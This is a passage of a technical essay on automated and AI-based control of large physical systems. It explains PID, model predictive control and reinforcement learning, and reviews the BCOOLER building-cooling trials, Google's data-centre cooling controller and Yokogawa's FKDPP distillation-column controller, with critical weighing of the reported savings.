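# AI management of large physical systems: what automated control can do and what it lacks

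## Control loops, layers of control and what managing toward a goal requires

Automatic control uses measurements and powered equipment to keep a physical system near a desired condition without a person working each valve or switch. Power grids, chemical plants, cooling plants and reservoirs all depend on it. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, dates process control as a discipline to about 1920, when large continuous plants for ammonia, oil refining and petrochemicals appeared. At first these plants had one operator for each valve, which soon became impractical. The earliest automatic devices switched a flow on or off, so the process swung around the desired value. During the 1920s plants moved to controllers that adjust continuously. In 1922 Nicolas Minorsky introduced a three-term controller for steering ships, and by 1939 the Taylor Instrument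 Company was selling a general-purpose version to industry.

Running a whole installation involves much more than holding one temperature or water level. Whole-system management means choosing and revising actions across all parts of a physical system, over every relevant time scale, to serve stated goals within the system's limits. Power grid operators, for instance, have to balance supply and demand within seconds, keep lines from overloading over minutes and hours, and make fuel or stored water last the season. A decision that saves money on one of these time scales can increase costs on another.

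### Feedback

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements and sets valves, generators, switches or other equipment. A person or another program gives it a set point, which is the value it should hold. Most controllers work by feedback. They repeatedly measure the output, subtract it from the set point, and adjust the input to shrink the difference.

Take a water tank with a set point of 50 units, from which customers draw 10 units an hour. A simple rule makes the inflow proportional to the error, say 2 units an hour for each unit of shortfall. This doesn't quite work. The level comes to rest at 45, because it takes a standing error of 5 to produce the inflow of 10 that the customers use up. A second term cures the fault by adding up the error over time, so that the inflow keeps rising until the error has gone. A third term responds to how fast the error is changing, which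 damps the correction before it overshoots. Together they make the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

u(t) = K · [ e(t) + (1/Tᵢ) · ∫ e(τ) dτ + T_d · de(t)/dt ]

Here u(t) is the input at time t (the inflow), e(t) is the error, or the set point minus the measured level, and the integral adds up the error e(τ) at every moment τ from the start of operation to the present. The gain K sets how strongly the controller reacts. The durations Tᵢ and T_d set the weights of the accumulated error and its rate of change.

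The formula doesn't describe the tank, so an engineer can tune its three numbers on the running plant without writing down a model of the plant. This largely explains why the method has lasted. But the formula uses only past and present errors and a straight-line extrapolation from them, so it can't take a forecast into account.

### Planning with a model, and learning from reward

Model predictive control (MPC) brings the future in explicitly. At each step a computer takes the latest measurements, searches for the sequence of inputs with the lowest total cost over a coming window, and sends only the first of those inputs to the equipment. Then it starts again with new measurements. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, state the general problem with random disturbances. Without the randomness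 it comes down to this:

minimise Σ c(uₖ, xₖ₊₁) over the steps k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ), uₖ ∈ U, xₖ₊₁ ∈ X

The window is N steps long. At step k, xₖ is the state of the system (the tank's level), uₖ is the input (the inflow) and dₖ is the forecast disturbance (the demand). The function f is the model, which gives the next state from the present state, input and disturbance; for the tank, xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ − dₖ. U is the set of inputs the equipment can deliver, X is the set of states the operators allow, and c is the cost of one step. In industry, c is typically a weighted sum of the squared distance from the set point and the squared change in the input, where the second term discourages abrupt moves. It can also be an amount of money, calculated as the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the product.

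Industry has used MPC since the mid-1970s, and by the end of the 1980s it was common in refineries and petrochemical plants, though Skogestad notes that other process industries adopted it far more slowly than expected. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that MPC can guarantee a system respects its limits in relation to a particular model, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the model f is. Bloor and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model error. A number in the model may be uncertain, such as the rate of a known leak, and the optimiser can allow for that with a range. Or the model's structure may be wrong, as when the tank has a second outlet that the model omits, and then a range of leak rates may not help. New measurements at every step correct some of the resulting error.

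Reinforcement learning moves most of the computing to an earlier stage. A program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually adjusts a decision rule so that it collects more. Engineers then install the finished rule, which turns measurements into actions without searching through plans. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, define the quantity to maximise as

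V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) ] over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

where π is the decision rule, or policy, sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action that the policy picks there, and r is the reward. E denotes the average over everything random, including the starting state. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and shrinks rewards that lie further off. The choice of γ matters more than it may seem. With hourly steps, a γ of 0.9 leaves an event one day ahead with about 8% of its weight, while 0.99 leaves it with about 79%. A reward is simply a cost with the sign reversed, so this is close kin to the MPC problem. Many learning algorithms alternate between estimating the total reward that follows each action under the present policy and shifting the policy toward the actions with the highest estimates.

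Reiter and colleagues find that engineers use MPC where measurements are scarce and a tractable model exists, and reinforcement learning where they can generate plenty of training data. Skogestad says in *Plantwide process control*, a set of course slides, that machine learning needs too much data to be realistic for process control and can be applied only once a plant is operating. A good simulator weakens both objections, but the policy's quality then depends on the simulator's. Hard limits are a more difficult problem, because a policy that earns the most reward on average may still cross one occasionally. Bloor and colleagues note that the standard constrained form of reinforcement learning typically satisfies limits only on average, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems.

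### The tank with a forecast

Now suppose the tank starts at 50 units, must stay at or above 30, and can receive at most 30 units an hour. Demand over the next three hours will be 10, 10 and 60 units. One controller only holds the level at 50, and the other has the demand forecast.

| Hour | Demand | Inflow when holding 50 | Level at end of hour | Inflow with forecast | Level at end of hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
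| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The level-holding controller holds the tank steady for two hours. In the third hour it opens the valve fully, but the level still falls by 30 units to 20. With demand spread evenly over the hour, the level drops below the floor after forty minutes. Better tuning would not have helped, because the error is zero until the heavy demand arrives, and by then even a fully open valve cannot keep up.

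Inflows of 15 in each of the first two hours would have been just enough to end on the floor of 30. The plan in the table adds 20 in each and ends at 40, a margin that would cover a third-hour draw of 70 instead of 60. Whether that margin is worth having depends on the cost function. If c is only the squared distance from 50, the permitted plan with the lowest total cost has inflows of 10, 25 and 30, and the tank ends at 35 with half the margin. An engineer who wants more has to add a term for it to the cost function or raise the floor. The length of the planning window also matters. Planning two hours ahead is enough here, but planning one hour ahead fails in the same way as holding the level.

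A policy trained by reinforcement learning could also fill the tank in time if its training included such peaks and its inputs included the forecast, or at least the hour of the day. Training only on steady demand would never have rewarded it for storing the extra water.

A simpler remedy is for someone to raise the set point to 70 at the start. The ordinary feedback loop then fills the tank in the first hour, holds that level through the second and also ends at 40. Industry mostly works this way, with simple loops at the bottom and a slower layer above them that chooses their set points.

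### The layers of an industrial installation

Skogestad's article in Control Global (2011) gives typical time scales for the layers of a chemical plant, from seconds for the fastest loops to weeks for scheduling. Skogestad's lecture slides *Supervisory control* identify who or what makes the decisions at each level. *The Control and Optimization Hierarchy*, a section of a process-control textbook, describes a company level above the plant, where managers revise corporate plans weekly, monthly or quarterly, often with linear programming (optimisation in which the cost and the limits are all straight-line functions). The arrangement looks roughly like this.

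| Layer | Time scale | Decision | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Weeks to quarters | How to divide production and raw materials among plants | Managers, often with a linear program |
| Scheduling | A day to weeks | What each part of the site should produce, and when | Managers and process engineers |
| Supervisory optimisation | Minutes to an hour | Set points for the fast loops | An operator, or software such as MPC |
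| Fast loops | Seconds | Valve positions, pump speeds | PID controllers |
| Interlocks | Whenever a limit is crossed | Forcing equipment into a safe state | Separate protective equipment |

Power plant dispatch is supervisory optimisation on the scale of a grid. Software works out every few minutes how much each plant should generate.

Each layer directs the one below it by sending it set points. In a reactor that gives off heat, for instance, one controller compares the composition of the product with its target and sends a temperature set point to a second controller, which adjusts the flow of cooling water. The upper loop has to be slower than the lower one, and Skogestad's rule of thumb is a factor of at least 4 and preferably 10. A simple loop with time constant τ closes a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the gap to its new set point in time t. After four time constants it has closed 98% of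 the gap, so the lower loop has nearly settled before the upper loop changes the set point again. At a factor of about 3 or less, the two loops start to interfere with each other and performance suffers.

Interlocks are separate from this chain of command. *Control systems*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes ordinary control within normal operating limits from functions that detect the onset of a hazard and end it, or that block an action which might start one. The block applies to both people and software. An interlock must act faster than the hazard develops, and it does not optimize or follow a schedule. Honeywell (2017) reproduces the drawing of protection layers in IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industry. The drawing places safety systems in their own layers outside basic control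 and operator supervision, with emergency response beyond them. In practice the separation is not always complete, since HSE acknowledges that control and protection may share elements such as logic, power supplies or the operators' screens.

Skogestad accepts that replacing all the layers with one large optimiser would be optimal in theory, but he objects that it needs a detailed dynamic model of everything, responds slowly, is hard to tune and costly to maintain, and copes badly with uncertainty. In 2011 he thought it safe to assume that no normal-sized chemical plant would ever use one. The case for layers assumes that the economics change much more slowly than the process. Skogestad himself notes that a batch process never reaches the steady state that the upper layers rely on. Bloor and colleagues add that when electricity prices and the process change at similar speeds, a sequence of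 separate steady-state optimisations no longer captures how an action now affects later choices.

The table also makes current practice look more automated than it is. According to *Supervisory control*, optimisation software above the control layers is rare, and manual control remains common. In many plants, people do the work of the upper layers using spreadsheets and experience.

### Advice and closed loop

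Control theorists use "closed loop" for any arrangement in which actions depend on a measurement rather than following a fixed sequence, so an operator who reads a gauge and turns a valve is closing a loop. Discussions of automation need a narrower meaning, so from here on "closed loop" means that the software's decisions reach the equipment without a person approving each one. In advisory use, the software proposes actions and a person decides.

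One installation can combine human approval with automatic control. An operator may approve a new temperature set point, after which a PID loop moves the cooling valve hundreds of times without further approval. Even with a closed loop, people still choose the goal and the limits and can switch the software off.

Advisory use is too slow for anything that must happen within seconds, but it gives a person the chance to catch a bad proposal. A good record in advisory use is weaker evidence that the system would work in a closed loop than it looks, because the operators have already filtered out the proposals they thought wrong.

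### Seven requirements

The list below is meant for comparing installations as different as a cooling plant and a national grid, and it does not come from any standard. It begins with what optimal operation needs in theory, according to Skogestad's course slides: an estimate of the present state, a model and an objective. The remaining items concern how equipment, other people and bad luck affect operation in practice.

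1. Knowing the system's state. Every decision starts from a measured or estimated present. If the tank's gauge reads 10 units too high, the plan that should end at 40 ends at 30.

2. Predicting it. Equipment has limited speed and capacity, so the useful moment to act often comes before the need is visible. Prediction takes in both the system's response to an action and outside influences such as weather and demand.

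3. A stated goal with its trade-offs. An optimiser gives no weight to anything that its cost function omits, as with the spare water in the tank. Where aims conflict, somebody has to say how much of one is worth giving up for another.

4. Acting within hard limits. Some breaches destroy equipment or injure people, and no later saving makes up for them. A good average is therefore no defence.

5. Coordinating parts, owners and time scales. An action that suits one unit can overload its neighbour, and one that suits this hour can use up tomorrow's reserve. Separate owners may also keep data to themselves or want different things.

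6. Coping with conditions not met before. Large systems run for decades, through failures, extreme weather and rebuilding that no model or training set fully covers. A controller has to act tolerably in such conditions, or else detect that it is outside its range early enough for people to take over.

7. Evidence that justifies handing over authority. The people who answer for a plant or a grid need grounds for trusting the software before it acts alone, and a successful trial in ordinary weeks reveals little about rare events. How much evidence is enough depends on the damage that a wrong action could do before a person or an interlock stops it.

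## A learning controller for building and data-centre cooling

Few learned controllers have run industrial equipment long enough for a fair comparison with existing controls. One exception is a controller for cooling large buildings, tested at two sites by DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. The controller works in the supervisory layer, choosing set points for the plant's ordinary feedback loops.

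### The plant and its set points

A chiller plant sends cold water through coils in a building, where it absorbs heat from the indoor air. The water then returns to the plant, and a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, moves the heat into a second loop of water, called condenser water. This loop carries the heat to an outdoor cooling tower, which releases it mainly by evaporation. In cold enough weather, the plant can cool the water without running the chillers' compressors, which is called free cooling.

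Running the tower's fans faster makes the condenser water colder, so the chiller uses less power, but the fans use more. In the plant model in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (Guo, Coffman and Barooah, 2022), fan power grows with the cube of the air flow, so 20% more air takes about 73% more power. Total power is lowest at an intermediate fan speed, which changes with the weather and the heat load. The best number of chillers to run also changes. In data that Luo and colleagues collected, two chillers drew more power than one at a load of 200 tons (a ton of cooling removes about 3.5 kilowatts of heat) but less than one at 800 tons.

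Most plants settle these matters with a Sequence of Operations, a set of rules that engineers write from experience and basic physics. The learned controller, BCOOLER, could instead change twelve values every five minutes. At one of the sites they were:

| Part of the plant | What the controller sets | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers | Water temperature at each of three chillers | 40–52°F |
| Chillers | Number running with compressors | 0–3 |
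| Free cooling | Number of chillers in this mode, and water temperature | 0–3, 42–52°F |
| Cooling towers | Number running, and water temperature | 1–3, 40–100°F |
| Condenser water | Number of pumps, and flow | 1–3, 700–5,400 gallons a minute |
| Chilled water | Number of pumps, and pressure difference | 1–3, 12.5–20 psi |

### How the controller picks an action

The reward is the negative of the plant's energy use over each five-minute step. At these sites, 59 limits restricted the actions themselves, such as a minimum temperature setting, and 24 restricted later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant.

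At every step the program generates up to 100,000 candidate actions, most of them close to the present settings, and drops any that break a limit on actions. For each remaining candidate, ten neural networks predict the plant's average power and the most extreme value of each of the 24 readings over the next 15 minutes. The networks share a design but start from different random weights and receive the training data in different orders. Their predictions therefore tend to be similar for situations that are common in the data and to vary more for rare ones, and the program uses this spread to measure its uncertainty.

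The program keeps action a only if, for every upper limit u on a reading,

μ_c(a) + α · σ_c(a) ≤ u

where μ_c(a) is the average of the ten predictions for that reading, σ_c(a) is their standard deviation, and α, here 1, sets the safety margin. (For a lower limit the signs reverse.) From the actions that remain, it normally takes the one with the smallest μ_E(a) + α · σ_E(a), the same sum for energy. An action with uncertain savings thus loses to one with slightly smaller but surer savings.

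In 5% of steps the program explores. It subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted energy and draws an action at random, with better odds for low scores. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) and three candidates remain, with these invented predictions:

| Action | Highest water temperature | Temperature plus margin | Power (kW) | Normal score | Exploring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
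| A | 44.2 ± 0.3 | 44.5 | 500 ± 10 | 510 | 490 |
| B | 44.4 ± 0.4 | 44.8 | 495 ± 25 | 520 | 470 |
| C | 44.7 ± 0.6 | 45.3 | 470 ± 10 | Discarded | Discarded |

C would use the least power, but the networks' predictions of its temperature differ too much. The program normally picks A. When it explores, it favours B, whose power use is less certain and might be lower than A's. The temperature filter applies in both cases, so the program never explores an action that it predicts will break a limit.

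The program checks each action against its limits before sending it, so those limits are certain to hold. Readings stay within their limits only if the predictions are right. Luo and colleagues say they could not guarantee this, and they accepted small violations. Such violations are tolerable when the result is a slightly warm shop, but a controller that allows them does not meet the requirement of acting within hard limits.

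The 15-minute window was also too short for some decisions. A chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so shutting one down required a forecast of whether the others could cope for that long. The engineers used handwritten rules to decide how many chillers to run. They left the order in which chillers take turns, which plays out over weeks, out of the experiment.

### The trouble with logged data

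Both sites had less than a year of records from operation under the old rules, and the team had no accurate simulator. The records were poor training data because fixed rules take nearly the same action whenever the same conditions return, so a network can predict energy use well from the weather and the load without using the actions. Early versions did this, which made them useless for choosing between two actions even though they were accurate by the usual measure.

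To catch the fault, the engineers wrote tests based on cooling experts' knowledge. For instance, if the load is low and the plant goes from two chillers to one, the predicted power should fall by about as much as it did in past data. They then cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and used different subsets of these for different predictions. The predictions still failed to reflect some relationships, such as the effect of the number of condenser pumps, until the team trained only on data from BCOOLER's own periods of control, discarding roughly ten times as much data recorded under the old rules. Because the plant yielded only about 300 new samples a day, the program had to explore, and it retrained every night on all the data so far.

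In a trial on a Google server floor, three hours of deliberate experimenting produced a better cooling controller than a week of passive data. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, built three controllers for the fans and water valves of the floor's air-handling units. They fitted the first controller's model to three hours of data collected while varying the controls randomly within a safe range, and the second's to a week of ordinary logs. The third also had three hours of data, but from a controller that always took the action it currently predicted to be best. Each controlled the floor's cooling for about a day. When temperature and pressure were close to target, the average cost of power and water was 110 units for the first, 118 for the second and 140 for the third. The trial was short, and the three controllers ran under somewhat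 different conditions.

Physical plants also change while the controller is running. Heat exchangers foul over months and recover at once when cleaned, and sensors drift. At one site, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one used to enforce the temperature limit, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F. This correction is useful, but when a technician recalibrates the sensor, it is wrong until new data replace the old.

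Writing down the limits took the most negotiation. The facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but nobody had asked them for a complete list in mathematical form. Some limits contradicted each other and left the program with no permitted action. In other cases, engineers found that the old rules led to actions that BCOOLER's limits forbade, so they loosened the limits.

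### Two live experiments

The two sites were a university chiller plant that served several campus buildings and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each test lasted three months in a season of changing temperatures. BCOOLER and the Sequence of Operations controlled the plant on alternate days, which gave them similar weather. Since a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight.

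A controller that lets the water warm up late in the day saves energy, but the next controller then has to use more to cool it again, so the analysts dropped the first two hours after each handover. To compare the controllers under similar conditions, they grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences.

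The savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use building, based on the order in which Luo and colleagues introduce them. Both figures are for the chiller plant's energy use, which is only part of a building's consumption, and are relative to Trane's rules at the same site. The engineers had already tuned those rules while preparing the plants, so Luo and colleagues reasonably infer that BCOOLER would save more against an average, untuned plant. But tuning the rules would achieve part of that larger saving without BCOOLER.

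It is harder to tell how much of the gain required learning. Savings were largest in cool weather and at low load, when the plant has spare capacity and the controller can choose how to use it. BCOOLER achieved some of its savings by often making the condenser water colder than the rules did. Savings also rose during the test, but more training data is only one possible reason, because the engineers also fixed software and the weather turned cooler. Nobody ran a well-built model predictive controller on the same plants. In the simulations by Guo and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning controller for a plant with a cold-water storage tank cut electricity costs by about 8% compared with rules, roughly what other researchers had reported for model predictive control on similar plants.

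BCOOLER kept within its limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. The building management system checked each action and could change it before it reached the equipment. If BCOOLER went too far past a limit or found no permitted action, control returned automatically to the Sequence of Operations. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off, and only a person at Trane could switch it back on.

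### Google's data centres

BCOOLER grew out of work on Google's own data centres, where the AI at first only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on years of sensor records. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to that of its computers. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out recommendations that would break a limit. The company claimed a 40% cut in cooling energy, which reduced all energy use beyond the computers' own by 15%. Its published evidence was a graph of one typical day, on which the ratio fell when the recommendations were turned on and rose again when they were turned off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the claim has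 been criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), operators had learned useful habits from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. They asked for this work to be automated, so Google let the system control the cooling directly. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reported that the algorithm managed cooling at several data centres by itself, while operators supervised it and could take back control at any time. The controller discarded actions whose predicted results were too uncertain, and the local control system checked every instruction again before carrying it out.

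Google gave the closed-loop version a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. It reported that energy use per ton of cooling was 12% below the historical baseline at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. A comparison with the past is weaker evidence than a comparison of alternating days, because equipment and weather may have changed, and Gamble and Gao describe no correction for either. The 30% and the earlier 40% also use different measures, so the gap between them is a poor estimate of the savings lost to the narrower range.

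### Reinforcement learning or predictive control

People often cite the Google system as an early industrial success of reinforcement learning, as Dalal (2018) did, writing with colleagues at DeepMind. Rawat accepts the experiments of Luo and colleagues as field evidence for reinforcement learning, but does not count Google's data centres unless a public primary source shows that the controller was more than predictive control. Neither of Google's two announcements uses the term "reinforcement learning". They describe a set of networks that predict the results of possible actions, and a search for the best action.

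The strongest opposing evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who write that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. They worked at the same companies and presumably knew. But they don't describe Google's algorithm, and for the details they cite only the 2018 announcement. Rawat's survey is not entirely consistent either, since it introduces BCOOLER as building on "earlier reinforcement learning for Google data-center cooling".

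The boundary between reinforcement learning and model predictive control is blurred. Lazic and colleagues present their server-floor controller as both. BCOOLER also predicts a short way ahead, searches, acts and starts again, much as a predictive controller does. The better reason to call it reinforcement learning is that, over days, it deliberately tries uncertain actions and revises its estimates from the results. It is unclear whether Google's controller did this too. Its performance improved as data accumulated, but ordinary retraining could explain that. Rawat's caution seems right for the 2016 advisory system. The closed-loop version probably used reinforcement learning, but this is undocumented. The label makes no difference to the savings, but it matters when someone uses the case to argue that a plant can safely learn by trial and error.

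### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most substantial recent result comes from a working data centre. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that was trained on stored records and run for a total of 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. The paper reports energy savings of 14–21% in the cooling system with no violation of safety or operating limits. BCOOLER's designers gained little from their logs, so success with this method probably depends on how much operators varied the settings in the past. The work was peer reviewed for a machine-learning conference, but the test was not independent, because the team that designed the controller also measured its performance and some team members work for a company, Global Data Solutions.

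Vendors' figures need more care. *As AI Stresses the Grid, R-Zero Looks to Reduce HVAC Use* (Russo, 2026) reports an internal study by R-Zero, a company whose software adjusts ventilation to the number of people present. R-Zero claims a 30% reduction in energy for heating, ventilation and cooling at a children's hospital in California. Ventilation there had previously run at fixed levels regardless of occupancy, so it was easy to improve on. The claimed saving of 23,000 kilowatt-hours implies a baseline of only about 77,000 kilowatt-hours for a site of 521,000 square feet. That is far too little for a whole hospital's use over a year, so the study must cover a short period or a small part of the site.

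Other figures come from simulations. Schneider Electric (2026), which sells building controls, estimates that AI saves an additional 7.2–12.7% of a building's energy, based on simulations it says it checked against pilot sites. Tomorrow's World Today's *New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%* describes Penn State software that the researchers tested on a simulated facility in Houston. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid-cooled computers, includes a more demanding test, in which a policy trained on a small installation must control larger ones that were not part of its training. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* announces a real trial but gives no results yet.

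All of the live results, from Google's first announcement onward, come from parties with a stake in the controller. The alternating-day tests at Luo's two sites remain the most convincing comparison because their design makes it much harder to choose a flattering baseline. Published research often falls well short of that standard. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that studies rarely connect prediction accuracy to actual energy savings.

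### Why cooling is a forgiving case

Even at this scale, Luo and colleagues found that no standard algorithm worked without major changes, and each site needed its own limits and data cleaning. But for several reasons, their task was easier than running a grid or a river system.

Each plant had a single owner, so when two limits conflicted, the engineers could ask the facility manager, who had the authority to relax one. The goal was also a single number that a meter records. Comfort entered only as limits, so nobody had to decide how many kilowatt-hours a degree of discomfort is worth. Luo and colleagues had tried to get such penalty values from people and found it very hard. A grid or a reservoir serves several parties who want different things, so its managers cannot avoid the question this way.

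Cooling also changes slowly, whereas a power grid can fail within seconds. The program had a minute to compute each action, and water temperatures drift over minutes, so an automatic check or a person can often step in before a poor set point does harm. The plant also had a complete fallback, because the old rules had run all of it for years and could take over immediately. With that fallback, the owner could use the new controller on alternate days, because a bad day would have wasted some electricity and caused a few complaints about the heat.

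## Reinforcement-learning control of a distillation column and a gas plant

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, software trained by reinforcement learning directly controls two valves on a distillation column, whereas BCOOLER chose set points and left the valves to ordinary feedback loops. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker that was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. Yokogawa, which builds industrial control systems, supplied the software and has since installed a larger version at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Nearly all the public evidence on both installations comes from the companies involved.

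### Why operators ran the column by hand

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. Heat boils the liquid at the bottom, and the vapour rises past cooler liquid running down. Where they meet, the component with the lower boiling point tends to move into the vapour and the other into the liquid, so the first collects at the top and the second at the bottom. When the boiling points are close, each contact separates the components only slightly, so the column needs many contacts and a lot of heat.

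The Yokkaichi column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, by removing other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. It is heated partly by waste heat and partly by steam, which costs money. The operators want to use as much of the waste heat as possible, but they also have to keep the liquid level in the column steady, because fluctuations can spoil the product. Rain or snow can make this harder by suddenly changing the air temperature.

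According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff recall trying to automate the job with the distributed control system, the standard computer system that runs a plant's control loops. They also tried advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to choose set points for those loops. Neither worked well enough. A PID loop corrects one error with one valve, so it cannot balance a steadier level against cheaper heat. Advanced process control can in principle, and the companies have not explained in any detail why it failed here.

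Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that the team had looked for a process that still needed frequent manual work. Most of the butadiene process was already highly automated, and the team did not want to replace control loops that worked. This was sensible engineering, but it meant that the new controller would be compared with people adjusting valves by hand.

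### An algorithm designed to need little data

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, says in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that a laboratory at the institute had built an earlier version to quickly train robots with many moving parts. Each part of the algorithm's name refers to a way of learning from fewer trials.

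Dynamic policy programming limits how far the policy can move in one round of learning. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, explain that it measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the old and new policies are identical and grows as they differ. If a learner maximises its expected reward minus a penalty proportional to this divergence, the update takes a simple form:

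π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) · exp(η · Q(s, a)) / Z(s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward that follows, η sets how much the policy changes in each round, and Z(s) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose that opening and closing a valve are equally likely, that the estimate for opening is higher by 1, and that η is 1. The probability of opening then rises from 50% to 73%. If the next round gives the same difference, it rises to 88%, and if it gives the opposite difference, it falls back to 50%. A learner that always switched to the action with the best estimate would have gone straight to 100%, even if the difference was noise, as many differences are when there are few trials.

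The kernel supplies the estimates of Q. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two situations are, and the estimate is a weighted sum of similarities to situations already met:

Q(s, a) ≈ Σ wᵢ · k((s, a), (sᵢ, aᵢ)) over the stored examples i

The value of k is close to 1 for nearly identical situations and, with a common choice of kernel, close to 0 for very different ones. The program learns by finding the weights wᵢ. If a column is slightly warmer than in any earlier trial, the program bases its estimate on trials that were nearly as warm, so it doesn't have to visit every combination of temperature, level and flow. However, the sum grows with the data. To keep the computation manageable, *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses a faster approximation of the kernel.

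The factorial part divides up the choice of action. If each valve has five possible moves, ten valves have 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10 million. Treating each valve as a separate choice leaves 5 × 10 = 50 options to evaluate, but a simple version of this scheme can miss moves that help only in combination. Separating the choices for the two valves at Yokkaichi would reduce 25 combinations to 10 options, so factorisation probably mattered much less there than it would across a whole plant.

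The original paper, *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018), applied the method to a simulation of a whole plant that makes vinyl acetate, a chemical used in glues and paints. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), which uses the same plant model, describes eight sections linked by recycling streams, with 36 built-in malfunctions such as pump failures and heavy rain. In the simulations by Zhu, Cui and colleagues, the version with the faster kernel learned a stable policy that increased production, and it performed about as well as a leading model-based controller.

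### Thirty trials on a water tank

Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa, one of the inventors, says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI's use in chemical plant operations* (2022) that FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials. An experiment on real equipment gives an idea of what a trial involves. Takami and colleagues used the earlier version of the algorithm, without the factorial part, on three water tanks that drain into one another. The program controlled a valve above the top tank and had to hold the bottom tank at 30% full. Every two seconds it changed the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points, and it received the reward

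R = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

which is 3 at the target and 0 when the tank is empty. Each trial started with an empty bottom tank and lasted 200 steps. Thirty trials took about four hours. The researchers repeated the whole training ten times with each of two sets of inputs, and compared the results with a PID controller.

| Controller | Time to settle within ±5% of target | Average level afterwards |
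|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| Learned, one reading per step | Did not settle | 26.56 ± 11.95% |
| Learned, four readings per step | 82 seconds | 31.36 ± 1.49% |

The successful learned policy opened the valve fully at the start and began closing it before the water reached the target, so it hardly overshot. The PID controller took longer but then held the level closer to 30%. It was also easier to beat because the researchers tuned it with a 1942 method that often produces overshoot. The failure with one reading per step is perhaps the more useful result. A single reading doesn't show how fast the water is rising, which may be why adding three more helped so much, but an engineer had to discover that they were needed.

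The number of trials in the final training run does not include this kind of work. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a later paper that also uses the simulated vinyl acetate plant, acknowledges that much of the time needed to set up a reinforcement-learning algorithm goes into tuning its parameters by trial and error. Gopalakrishnan estimates that a typical deployment takes one to two years.

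Learning in thirty trials would matter most if the software had to learn on the real column, where each mistake could waste product. At Yokkaichi it learned in a simulator, where an extra trial takes only computing time. Gopalakrishnan says FKDPP avoids depending too heavily on the simulator's accuracy, but has not published a test of this. Engineer Live's *AI agency* goes further, claiming that the method "works without predefined models". That is true only in the sense that nobody gives the algorithm the plant's equations, because the simulator it learns from is itself a model.

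### From the simulator to the valves

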